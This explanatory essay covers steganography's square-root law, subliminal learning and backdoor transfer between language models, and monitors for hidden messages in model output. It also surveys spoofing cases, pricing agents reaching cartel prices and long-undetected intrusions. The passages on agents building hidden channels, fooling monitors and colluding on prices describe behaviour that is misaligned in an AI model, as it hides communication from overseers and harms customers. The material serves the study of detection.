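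The theorem shows that if the message grows faster than √n, some detector eventually makes almost no mistakes, and if it grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guessing.

The law doesn't require the pixels in a picture to be independent of one another, and in real pictures they aren't. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved it for material in which each element depends on the one before, provided that the sender's changes are independent of one another. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested three methods that people used to hide messages and found that the performance of the detectors of the day followed the law.

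A sender with a perfect model leaves no trace to accumulate. Wang and Moulin (2008), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, studied systems in which the altered material has exactly the same distribution as the original, so that no statistical test can reliably detect the message. The safe amount then grows in proportion to the material:

| Material available | Safe message with a perfect model | Safe message with an imperfect model |
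|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times as much | 4 times as long | 2 times as long |
| 100 times as much | 100 times as long | 10 times as long |
| 10,000 times as much | 10,000 times as long | 100 times as long |

In a dissertation on hiding messages in digital images, Tomas Filler doubts that anyone will have a perfect model of real photographs. Their distribution reflects the world they depict, which may be impossible to know exactly, and as of 2011 nobody had built a perfectly secure system for hiding messages in them. But the warden doesn't know the distribution either, and has to estimate it from examples. The simple theorem doesn't account for this, so a real sender may be able to hide rather more without being detected than the theorem implies.

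Ker also proved that the secret key has to grow at least in proportion to the message. If the prisoners' key is too short, a sufficiently accurate detector can find even messages that would otherwise be short enough to be safe. The prisoners therefore have to agree on a long enough key before the warden starts watching.

### Wardens who interfere, and keys that leak

A warden can alter messages as well as read them. During the Second World War, postal censors sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they had a hidden meaning. In another case from the last century, a censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

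Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found that if the sender and receiver don't share a secret key, the number of errors enough to destroy a hidden message grows no faster than the square root of the length of the material. Spreading a message over more material therefore makes it easier to destroy.

Something other than the messages sometimes exposes the sender. In June 2010, the FBI reported that Russian spies had hidden information in pictures they posted online. Filler describes this as the first officially reported use of steganography on the internet. According to the news reports he cites, investigators could read the messages because they had the keys.

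### Preferences hidden in numbers

Hidden information can also reach a receiver without anyone intending to send it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. They then train a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student often answers "cat".

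Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but much less consistently in openly available models. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when training could adjust the whole student model instead of only a small add-on. They concluded that the add-on method, a common shortcut called LoRA, caused the effect.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this conclusion was wrong. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that could change completely. With 500,000 lists, the second kind of student also developed a strong preference for cats. Feng and colleagues suggest that limits on training favour simple changes, and that a liking for cats accounts for the numbers more simply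 than memorising thousands of lists does.

The preference takes up very little of the available room. The teacher adds up to ten numbers to each list, so 25,800 lists contain up to 258,000 added numbers. Identifying one favourite animal out of a hundred takes less than seven bits of information.

The main limit is that the teacher and student should start as the same model. Cloud and colleagues thought this was necessary because, in theory, if two models have the same starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training one to imitate the other's outputs also moves its weights towards the other's. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this limit in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every student in a control group did, and measured how much more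 likely those students had become to name it.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

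The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is far weaker. The shared weights work roughly like the prisoners' key, letting the student pick up something in the numbers that means nothing to most other readers.

Numbers that look ordinary to a person can still be statistically unusual. Tang and colleagues also replaced every number the teacher had written with a random one, keeping only how often each number appeared. In Pythia, the new lists still produced 40 to 92% of the effect, so much of the preference was in the frequencies. A monitor with data on how often an unbiased model writes each number could have detected it there. In OLMo, the frequencies accounted for only 5 to 36%, so most of the signal must have been in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompts.

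In a related experiment that Feng and colleagues describe, the teacher answered ordinary questions, and a filter removed every answer that seemed to hint at the teacher's preference. That preference did pass between different kinds of model. Investigators later found that the remaining answers still contained subtle traces of it, which people and language models could often identify by reading the answers.

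The effect is also fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when given the same background instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) got a meaningful effect in one of four models with the original method, and none for more complicated ideas such as "AI is superior to humans". The effect may not be limited to simple ideas, though. A paper from October 2026 by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues cite, reports that skills and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) can also transfer. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that process images.

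### Detecting messages in what models write

Deliberate messages between AI systems are closer to the prisoners' problem. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents with ordinary tools can already set up working hidden channels, so a lack of cryptographic expertise no longer stops them.

Cachin's test is hard to apply to the reasoning that models write down as they work. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody has a trustworthy sample of innocent reasoning, and that collecting one would require already knowing which texts contain hidden messages. Normal writing also varies a lot between models. Many researchers therefore ask another model whether a text looks suspicious, but hidden content can look entirely normal, and strange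 wording may be a harmless by-product of training.

Anwar and colleagues look at what the message does for its reader instead. They give it to the intended receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code, and compare how much it helps each of them with some task:

gap = (receiver's improvement) − (sentinel's improvement)

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each solve half of a set of problems without the message. With it, the receiver solves 80% and the sentinel 55%. The receiver gains 30 percentage points and the sentinel only 5, so the gap is 25 points, and five-sixths of the message's usefulness to the receiver is hidden from the sentinel. This gap can reveal a hidden message even when its text has exactly the normal distribution. In controlled experiments, the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of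 the monitor. But whoever runs the test has to guess what the message is for. A secret about shipping dates won't help anyone solve equations, so a test with equations would show no gap.

Detectors can also examine the model itself. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes models trained to hide 32-bit secrets in their answers. Their average scores on standard tests fell by only 0.8% to 6.4%, so general performance was little help in detecting them. Probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, detected every model in the first set at thresholds chosen for a 5% false-positive rate. This required comparing each model with an unmodified copy, which an outside monitor may not have.

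Rewriting a model's answers, as the wartime censors did with telegrams, can destroy a hidden message without anyone having to find it. Rewriting only the answers that a detector flags takes less work than rewriting them all. However, *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) warns that protection then depends on the detector as well as the rewriting, and that uneven detection can leave some channels exposed.

### From hidden messages to hidden harm

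Together, the theorems imply that someone who knows exactly what normal behaviour is has plenty of room to make choices within it, but they don't help a wrongdoer predict which choices lead to disaster.

A wrongdoer who doesn't know exactly what normal behaviour looks like faces something like the square-root law. Suppose an employee slants many small decisions, each slightly different from what colleagues would decide. Over 100 times as many decisions, the employee can slant only ten times as many at the same risk of detection, assuming the monitor keeps adding up the right evidence. Harm that depends on steady repetition must therefore become less and less frequent to stay hidden.

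The law limits the number of hidden bits, but this is much less of an obstacle to harm that depends on a single decision, because the damage that a bit can do varies enormously. One bit is enough to choose between apricots and biscuits, or to tell an accomplice to go ahead.

Hidden messages are also easier to conceal than harm because their meaning depends on a secret key, and without it the sender's choices may look random forever. Harmful choices depend instead on facts about the world, such as the foresighted trader's prices. A monitor that has those facts can use them as the key, but if it lacks them, it is in much the same position as the warden without the key.

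People other than the intended receiver may also notice the effects of harm. Even if no letter ever looks suspicious, the warden will find two empty cells after an escape and know that something went wrong, though too late to prevent it. After a close election or a run on a weak bank, a monitor may not be able to tell even that something went wrong, because both also happen without any wrongdoer.

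## Market manipulation made of normal-looking trades

Financial markets are a good place to study whether harm built from ordinary acts becomes visible as it accumulates. Exchanges record every order, investigators can review the records years later, and gains and losses are measured in money. Economists have also worked out exactly how much a trader can gain while their trades blend in with everyone else's.

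### Kyle's insider

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market with three kinds of traders. An insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. Market makers set the price and trade with everybody else. They see only the combined order of the insider and the noise traders, so the noise trading camouflages the insider's trades.

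In the simplest version, everyone trades once. The share's value v follows a bell curve with mean p₀ and standard deviation s. The noise traders' net order u (negative for a sale) follows an independent bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation n. The insider sees v but not u, and chooses an order x. The market makers see the total, x + u, and set the price equal to the share's average value given that total, so they break even on average.

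Suppose the price rises by λ for every share of net buying. The insider then expects a profit of

(v − p₀ − λx)x

which is greatest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The market makers know that the insider will reason this way, and only one value of λ makes their prices right on average:

λ = s/(2n)

Substituting this into the insider's best order gives

x = (n/s)(v − p₀)

Since v − p₀ has a standard deviation of s, the insider's order has a standard deviation of n, the same as the noise traders' order. Both orders also follow bell curves centred on zero. Someone who saw one of them without knowing the share's value therefore couldn't tell whose it was, just as a monitor couldn't pick out the foresighted trader from a list of buying days.

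The insider's expected profit is ns/2, where n is the standard deviation of noise trading and s is the standard deviation of the share's value. The trade also reveals some of the insider's information through the price. For someone who has seen the price, the variance of the share's value falls from s² to s²/2.

If noise trading has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares and the share's value has a standard deviation of $2, the insider's expected profit is ½ × 10,000 × $2, or $10,000. An insider who learns that the share is worth $2 more than people expect buys 10,000 shares. This raises the price by $1 on average and leaves a profit of $1 a share. Buying 20,000 shares would raise the price by the full $2 and leave no profit.

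The insider can therefore profit by hiding among ordinary trades, but the volume of those trades limits the profit. If noise trading doubled, the insider's order and profit would both double. The limit applies even if nobody catches the insider. Market makers move the price against every large order, whoever placed it, and the noise traders bear the loss.

If the expected amount of noise trading were known, a monitor could still get some evidence of an insider from the total orders. The insider's trades double the variance of the total order, which provides about 0.22 bits of evidence per round. If the insider had new information every round, collecting 20 bits would take about 90 rounds.

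Even this clue disappears when the insider can spread the trading over a day. As the rounds of trading get closer together, the insider's expected profit doubles, to $20,000 in the example, and the price reflects all the insider's information by the end of the day. Kyle's equations imply that the total flow of orders then has exactly the distribution it would have without an insider. Someone who could see each trader's orders separately would have a better chance of spotting the insider, whose trades, unlike the noise traders', tend to go in the same direction from one moment to the next.

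Kyle's insider moves the price towards the share's true value, whereas a manipulator profits by moving a price away from where it would otherwise be, which is impossible in the model. If the market could absorb more trading at some times than at others, a trader could distort the price cheaply and then trade heavily at the wrong price, with no limit on the profit. Kyle concludes that the market's capacity to absorb trades must stay constant in equilibrium, though this isn't guaranteed in real markets.

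### The flash crash

Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, did this with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. He admitted manipulating its price on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014, according to *Release Number 7480-16* from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American futures regulator.

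One of those days was 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash". The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell more than 600 points in five minutes, according to Sarao's lawyers, Dechert (2020). The exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and most shares had recovered about 15 minutes later.

Each of Sarao's orders was a valid offer to sell, and traders on electronic markets cancel or change most of their orders. But his volumes were far from normal. According to the criminal complaint, as quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading, he modified orders for more than 20 million contracts that day, while the rest of the market modified fewer than 19 million. For more than two hours before the crash, his offers made up 20 to 29% of the sell orders on the exchange's book.

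A count of modified orders by trader would have put him at the top, and the regulator had the data to do one. James Moser, its acting chief economist at the time, recalled in Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) that investigators had the exchange's entire order book but hadn't thought to look for spoofing. The case is good evidence that people can overlook something very unusual when they aren't looking for it, but it doesn't show that spoofing is statistically invisible.

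Sarao continued for nearly four years after the crash. The law firm Hagens Berman says that its whistleblower client prompted the American cases against him and that he made more than $40 million in profits. British police arrested him in April 2015. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and the regulator proposed more than $38 million in sanctions and a permanent trading ban, according to Lofchie's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*. He spent four months in jail after his arrest, and in 2020 a judge added only a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the leniency to his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other cheats.

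How much of the crash Sarao caused is still disputed. CFTC (2015) alleged only that he contributed to the market conditions that led to it. The official report of September 2010 didn't mention him and focused on an automated program that an investment company had used to sell about $4.1 billion of E-mini contracts in an already volatile market. The FBI's affidavit, published as *Sarao complaint*, argues that he added to the surplus of sell orders that the report had named as a cause.

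The economists Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later concluded that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash. The timing gives this some support, since the main run of his orders ended at 1:40 p.m., about five minutes before prices reached their lowest point. He also manipulated the market on at least 11 other days without a similar crash. His orders may have weakened the market on a day when it was already fragile. If so, the crash was probably an unforeseen by-product of his attempts to move prices a little.

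### Eight years at JPMorgan

In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million to settle American charges over spoofing in precious-metals and Treasury markets. The total included a fine of about $436 million, $312 million to compensate other traders, and $172 million in gains the bank gave up. The futures regulator found that JPMorgan's traders had placed hundreds of thousands of deceptive orders between 2008 and 2016. Even 200,000 would average about 100 every trading day.

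A large bank has many honest reasons to place orders in these markets and then cancel them. It trades for clients, protects itself against price changes and adjusts its offers as prices move. But the regulator found that the bank had failed to stop the spoofing despite alerts from its own surveillance system, questions from the exchange's operator and allegations by one of its traders.

The regulator had missed the manipulation too. In 2013, after five years and some 7,000 hours of work, it closed an investigation into complaints about the silver market without finding a basis for charges. JPMorgan's settlement seven years later covered silver trading from the same years. In 2018 John Edmonds, a former trader at the bank, pleaded guilty and admitted that he had learned the practice from senior colleagues. The bank accepted the facts as part of its settlement, so there is little dispute about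 what happened.

The JPMorgan traders left more evidence every day for eight years, and some of it set off alarms, but nobody put the evidence together and acted on it. This fits Axelsson's concern that people stop trusting alarms when most of them are false.

### Jane Street in India

On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred the American trading firm Jane Street from the country's markets, accusing it of manipulating share indexes on 21 days. The firm denies the accusation. The details are in the order, which India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) sent to its members as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

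Most of the case concerns the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, and options whose payout depends on its level on a particular day. SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024. SEBI alleges that the firm bought ₹43.7 billion of bank shares and related futures that morning, supporting the index, while building up options equivalent to a ₹321 billion bet that the index would fall. In the afternoon the firm sold nearly all the shares and futures at a loss, and the index dropped. SEBI calculates that the firm made ₹7.3 billion on the options that day.

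The markets involved differ enormously in size:

| Market on 17 January 2024 | Turnover | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the index | ₹292 billion | 4,675 (trading all three of the largest) |
| Bank Nifty futures | ₹326 billion | 26,593 |
| Bank Nifty options (share equivalent) | ₹103 trillion | 1,615,011 |

Kyle's cap applies to a single market. According to SEBI, Jane Street lost money in a small market and made its profits in one with 353 times the turnover and far more traders. Over the 18 days it studied most closely, SEBI counts losses of ₹2 billion on shares and futures and profits of ₹44.7 billion on options.

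Buying bank shares and trading options are both everyday activities, but again the volumes stood out. While Jane Street was buying on the morning of 17 January, it accounted for 15 to 25% of trading in most of the bank shares. It accounted for 23% in Kotak Mahindra Bank, where the next largest participant accounted for 8%. Even so, SEBI traces its inquiry to press reports from April 2024 about Jane Street's lawsuit against another firm for allegedly using its secret strategy. A hearing in the case revealed that the strategy involved Indian options.

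Some of SEBI's evidence is weaker than it looks. SEBI measured Jane Street's influence by adding up how far each of the firm's share purchases was priced above or below the previous trade. By this measure, Jane Street pushed the index up by 49,048 points and everyone else pushed it down by 49,194. The index stood at only about 47,000, so these can't be real effects on its level. The figures do show that the firm kept paying more than the last price, but any buyer in a hurry would do the same.

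SEBI also chose the days partly by ranking them by the firm's options profits, so profits on those days would have been large with or without manipulation. SEBI stresses that profit is no sign of illegality. Its better evidence is the repeated pattern of buying and selling. SEBI argues that on 15 of the days the firm bought heavily and then reversed its purchases, at an overall loss, with no plausible reason except the effect on its options.

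Jane Street says it was doing index arbitrage, which means buying whichever of two related assets is relatively cheap and selling the other. An arbitrage trader expects to lose on one side and gain on the other, so the losses alone are weak evidence of manipulation. But the two sides would normally be about the same size. On 17 January, by SEBI's figures, the options position was 7.3 times as large as the purchases of shares and futures, so most of it was a bet on a fall.

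*Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the firm's lawyer also told a tribunal that the index's shares had risen when Jane Street was selling. If that happened often, it weakens the case against the firm, but a price can rise because other people are buying and still be lower than it would have been without a trader's selling.

*Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reports the firm's claim that two earlier reviews, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, cleared it in late 2024 after examining trades up to April of that year. Outlook Business' *Sebi vs Jane Street* describes the exchange's review as limited to a handful of shares in the first hour of trading. A review that narrow could easily miss a connection between morning purchases and the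 options the firm held until the end of the day.

Jane Street deposited the alleged gains of ₹48.4 billion (about $503 million), and SEBI lifted the ban later that July. By October 2026, however, the firm had not resumed trading in India. On 21 October, the tribunal reserved its decision on whether SEBI must hand over more records, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI's investigation is still open, and there is no final ruling on the manipulation charge.

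### Why regulators ask about purpose

SEBI's lawyer told the tribunal that Jane Street should explain the reasons for its trades instead of questioning the investigation. If the firm could satisfy SEBI that it hadn't manipulated the market, the order would "probably be vacated", as quoted in Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). Regulators ask for reasons because the same trades can be honest or dishonest depending on the trader's intent. Market makers cancel orders all day as prices change, so a ban on cancelling would drive them out of the market. American law therefore defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before anyone can accept it.

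An order doesn't record the trader's intention, so investigators have to infer it. One way is to look for other holdings that gain value if the suspicious trades move the price. SEBI treated four Jane Street companies, based in India, Singapore and Hong Kong, as a single trader. The Indian company's day trading in shares consistently lost money, and SEBI found a possible reason only when it looked at those trades alongside the whole group's options.

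Investigators check whether trades that might be ordinary in themselves are also ordinary in context. Knowing who made money helps them decide where to look, but it doesn't prove misconduct. A researcher who worked out a share's value from public documents would trade exactly like Kyle's insider and make the same profit. Trading data can't show how each of them learned the value, so investigators need other evidence, which can come from phone records, messages and colleagues willing to testify.

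### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Looking for intent fails to detect harm that nobody intended. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple pricing programs can learn to charge the high prices of a cartel without being told to. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps updating its estimate of the long-term profit from each possible action. Each program chose among 15 prices, remembered only the prices from the previous round, and could communicate with the others only through its prices.

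With two sellers, profits were typically about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the level a monopolist would earn. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%. When the economists made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. This looks like the threat of a price war that keeps members of a human cartel from undercutting each other.

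The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to stabilize, which would take far too long in many real markets. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin later argued that some of these high prices arise because the programs stop experimenting too early to learn that undercutting is profitable. This distinction hardly matters to a monitor, because either way customers pay too much and there is no agreement between sellers.

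Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji extended the idea to financial trading. They placed several informed traders, each run by a separate Q-learning program, in a market based on Kyle's model, and the programs learned to earn more than they would have under competition. When prices had little noise, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading, much as the pricing programs punished price cuts. When prices had more noise, the programs all tended to give up on aggressive trading after bad luck, and this shared mistake kept profits high. Prices also became less informative.

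This would be hard to spot because, in Kyle's model, colluding makes a group's trading look more ordinary than competing would. In the earlier example, a lone insider expects to make $10,000. If ten insiders have the same information and compete, they expect to make about $5,750 between them, because each one's buying raises the price for the others. Their combined order has a standard deviation of about 31,600 shares. To share the full $10,000, they must trade less, reducing that standard deviation to 10,000 shares, the same as for noise trading.

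Newer programs need far less practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents based on the language model GPT-4 set prices in a market like Calvano's for 300 rounds. They told the agents to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation, but prices settled well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially affected how high prices went. A company could therefore write a harmless-looking instruction and get cartel prices without realising it.

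Stephanie Assad and colleagues found some evidence in a real market by studying German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. Stations without local competitors saw no such rise, so the software probably wasn't just setting prices more skilfully. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing, and they couldn't see what the programs had learned.

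Each price in these examples can look normal, since costs, demand and ordinary competition can all produce a high price. Detecting the harm requires comparing prices with an estimate of what they would have been under competition. This estimate is difficult to make, especially if every seller in the market uses similar software, because no competitive market is left to serve as the base distribution.

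### The cases nobody has found

A whistleblower exposed Sarao, Jane Street's own lawsuit drew attention to its trading, and a former trader helped reveal the practices at JPMorgan. These cases show that people can do a great deal of unusual trading before anyone acts, but not how much harm people do through trading that really is ordinary, because such cases are the least likely to be discovered.

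Suppose 100 people are manipulating a market, 10 of them crudely and 90 subtly. If investigators catch half of the crude ones and 1% of the subtle ones, they will find five crude cases and about one subtle case. Anyone who studied only the known cases would wrongly conclude that most manipulation is crude.

Surveillance has the same bias when investigators design it around past cases. In both the United States and India, officials became better at finding a kind of misconduct they already knew about. After his arrest, Sarao taught American officials how to recognise cheats in the order book, and the government reprogrammed its detection software, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. Prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen people with spoofing. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*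 (2026) reports that SEBI took action in September 2026 against two related firms over futures trades that it linked to profits on options.

The economists Carole Comerton-Forde and Tālis Putniņš compared prosecuted cases of closing-price manipulation with ordinary trading, and used a statistical model to separate how often manipulation happens from how often authorities catch it. They estimated that traders manipulate about 1% of closing prices and that authorities detect only a small fraction of these cases. In a later study of insider trading, Vinay Patel and Putniņš estimated that the true amount was at least four times what prosecutions reveal.

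These estimates depend on undetected cases resembling the prosecuted ones closely enough for a model to recognise them. They would miss a manipulator whose trades were ordinary and whose linked positions were in a market the researchers didn't study.

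## Computer intrusions that blend in with normal activity

Known cases of market manipulation provide little evidence of how long a careful wrongdoer can go unnoticed, but investigators who find a computer intruder can often follow the records back to the day of entry. Security firms call the time between entry and discovery the dwell time, which ranges from minutes to years.

Many intruders who remain in a system for a long time "live off the land", using the system's own legitimate tools and accounts instead of foreign software. A monitor that scans for known malicious programs then has little to detect, and the intruder's activity resembles an ordinary administrator's. Other intruders hide inside something their targets already trust, such as a software update.

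### A second phone

Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. From February 2020, the service hid a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder remote access) in Orion's updates. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, but the intruders exploited only a smaller group of valuable targets, mainly for espionage. The Washington Times (2021) put that group at nine federal agencies and 100 companies.

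The backdoor went unnoticed for about nine months after customers began installing it, and the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for longer. GAO first dated the start of the campaign to September 2019, but its later report, *Cybersecurity* (2022), dated the break-in to as early as January 2019, nearly two years before it was discovered. The later report also found that some agencies had preserved their data much better than others, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

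FireEye, a security company that was one of the victims, found the intruders in late November 2020. Its chief executive told Congress how in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021). An alert showed that a second phone had been registered on an employee's account to receive login codes. This often happens when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff followed up and learned that the employee hadn't registered the phone. More than 100 people then joined the investigation. After following almost every other lead, they took the Orion software apart and found the backdoor.

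The registration was ordinary in itself. It was unusual only because the employee had no new phone, which no log recorded but FireEye could learn by asking. In an organisation of 3,000 people who each replace their phone every three years, about three such registrations would occur each day, which is few enough to ask about, whereas nobody could ask about every file those people opened.

Senator Mark Warner complained that the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity operation had missed the intrusion. It later emerged that officials had seen signs of it. In May 2020, the Justice Department noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion but didn't realise what it meant, according to WIRED reporting quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. An office of the Commerce Department apparently scanned a related backdoor file in August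 2020, but Krebs on Security (2021) could not establish what, if anything, its staff did about it.

The intruders' behaviour was therefore not perfectly ordinary, and at least one monitor picked it up. As with the alerts at JPMorgan, nobody worked out what the signal meant, which is hard to do when most odd traffic is harmless. The intruders also gave FireEye little to notice. Mandia told the Senate that they had been in its network for several months but were active for only a few hours at a time, sometimes a week apart, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network*.

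FireEye's discovery of the backdoor exposed the campaign at other organisations too. The company told SolarWinds on 12 December and published ways of recognising the backdoor the next day, so other organisations could look for a known sign instead of having to spot unusual activity. According to Mandia, the other victims did not know that anyone had broken in until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

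An intruder who uses the same backdoor on many targets has to get past all of their monitors. If each of the 109 organisations had an independent 1% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice would be about 67%. Large-scale harm can therefore be harder to hide than harm to a single victim, even if each victim's monitor is poor, provided that a victim who notices tells the others.

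### Five years of doing very little

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that American agencies attribute to the Chinese state. China has publicly denied involvement. In February 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners reported in an advisory that the group had entered the networks of several organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The group had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years.

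Volt Typhoon relied on valid accounts and living-off-the-land techniques. It studied each organisation beforehand, including how its staff normally behaved. In statistical terms, the group was estimating the base distribution, which any monitor also has to do.

Once inside, the group did little except explore and check that its access still worked, sometimes returning to the same organisation over several years. Based on this behaviour and the choice of targets, the agencies assessed "with high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt essential services in a future crisis or conflict, and concluded that it was not there to spy. This is an inference about intentions, and the predicted disruption had not happened. The evidence for the long stay is stronger because it comes from the agencies' own investigations of victims' networks.

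One victim was the Electric Light and Water Department in Littleton, Massachusetts. According to the American Public Power Association, the FBI called Nick Lawler of the utility shortly before Thanksgiving 2023. The caller said that Littleton was one of about 200 victims and asked him to click on a link sent to his personal email address. Lawler suspected a scam and still had doubts after calling the FBI's local office to check, so the genuine warning looked more suspicious than anything the intruders had done.

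The intruders had been in Littleton's systems for ten months, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of an article about the case, credits the utility's divided network with keeping them out of the part that controls physical equipment, which it did without anyone having to detect them first.

### Half a second

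XZ Utils is a free compression program included in many versions of Linux. For years, an unpaid volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained it. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless improvement, the first of many. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) finds that the early contributions seem fine even in retrospect. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the program directly, and in March 2023 released a new version.

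On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor to xz that would have let an attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. Andres Freund, an engineer who says he is not a security researcher, found it after noticing that logins on some test systems were using too much processing power and that a debugging tool was reporting errors. A failed login that used to take 0.299 seconds now took 0.807 seconds. He announced the backdoor on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Few versions of Linux had adopted the compromised program by then, and most of those were pre-release versions.

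For the first 28 months, Jia Tan's contributions were what an honest volunteer would have sent, so no monitor could have caught Jia Tan by comparing them with an honest volunteer's work. Jia Tan resembled the imaginary programs in Cohen and colleagues' proof, which match human behaviour exactly until a chosen moment. A long record of good behaviour was weak evidence of what would come next. One person discovered the backdoor after becoming curious about a half-second delay, which was a side effect of the harmful code.

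During 2022, several strangers wrote to complain about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over control. Volunteer projects often receive such messages, so nobody had a reason to check whether the senders were real. The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of their addresses had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, which suggests that someone had invented these people to put pressure on Collin.

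Jia Tan's reputation also made early warnings easier to explain away. On 4 March, developers at the Linux company Red Hat began seeing errors in the part of the program that contained the backdoor. Jia Tan offered a supposed fix, which the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* calls an effective misdirection. Developers might have questioned the same fix more closely if it had come from a stranger.

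| Case | What the intruders reached | How long they went unnoticed | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | Nearly two years at SolarWinds, about nine months among its customers | An alert about one employee's phone |
| Volt Typhoon | Networks in communications, energy, transport and water | At least five years in some networks, ten months at Littleton | Investigations by American agencies; at Littleton, a call from the FBI |
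| XZ Utils | A program in mostly pre-release versions of Linux | 28 months of harmless work, then five weeks with the backdoor | Slow logins and error reports |

### How long intruders usually last

Some intrusions became famous partly because they lasted so long. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the security company Mandiant, draws on a much larger set of investigations. In 2025, the median dwell time, or time an intruder was present before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intrusions with a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average.

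Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up a victim's data and demand money, 44% of victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers, who have to reveal themselves to get paid.

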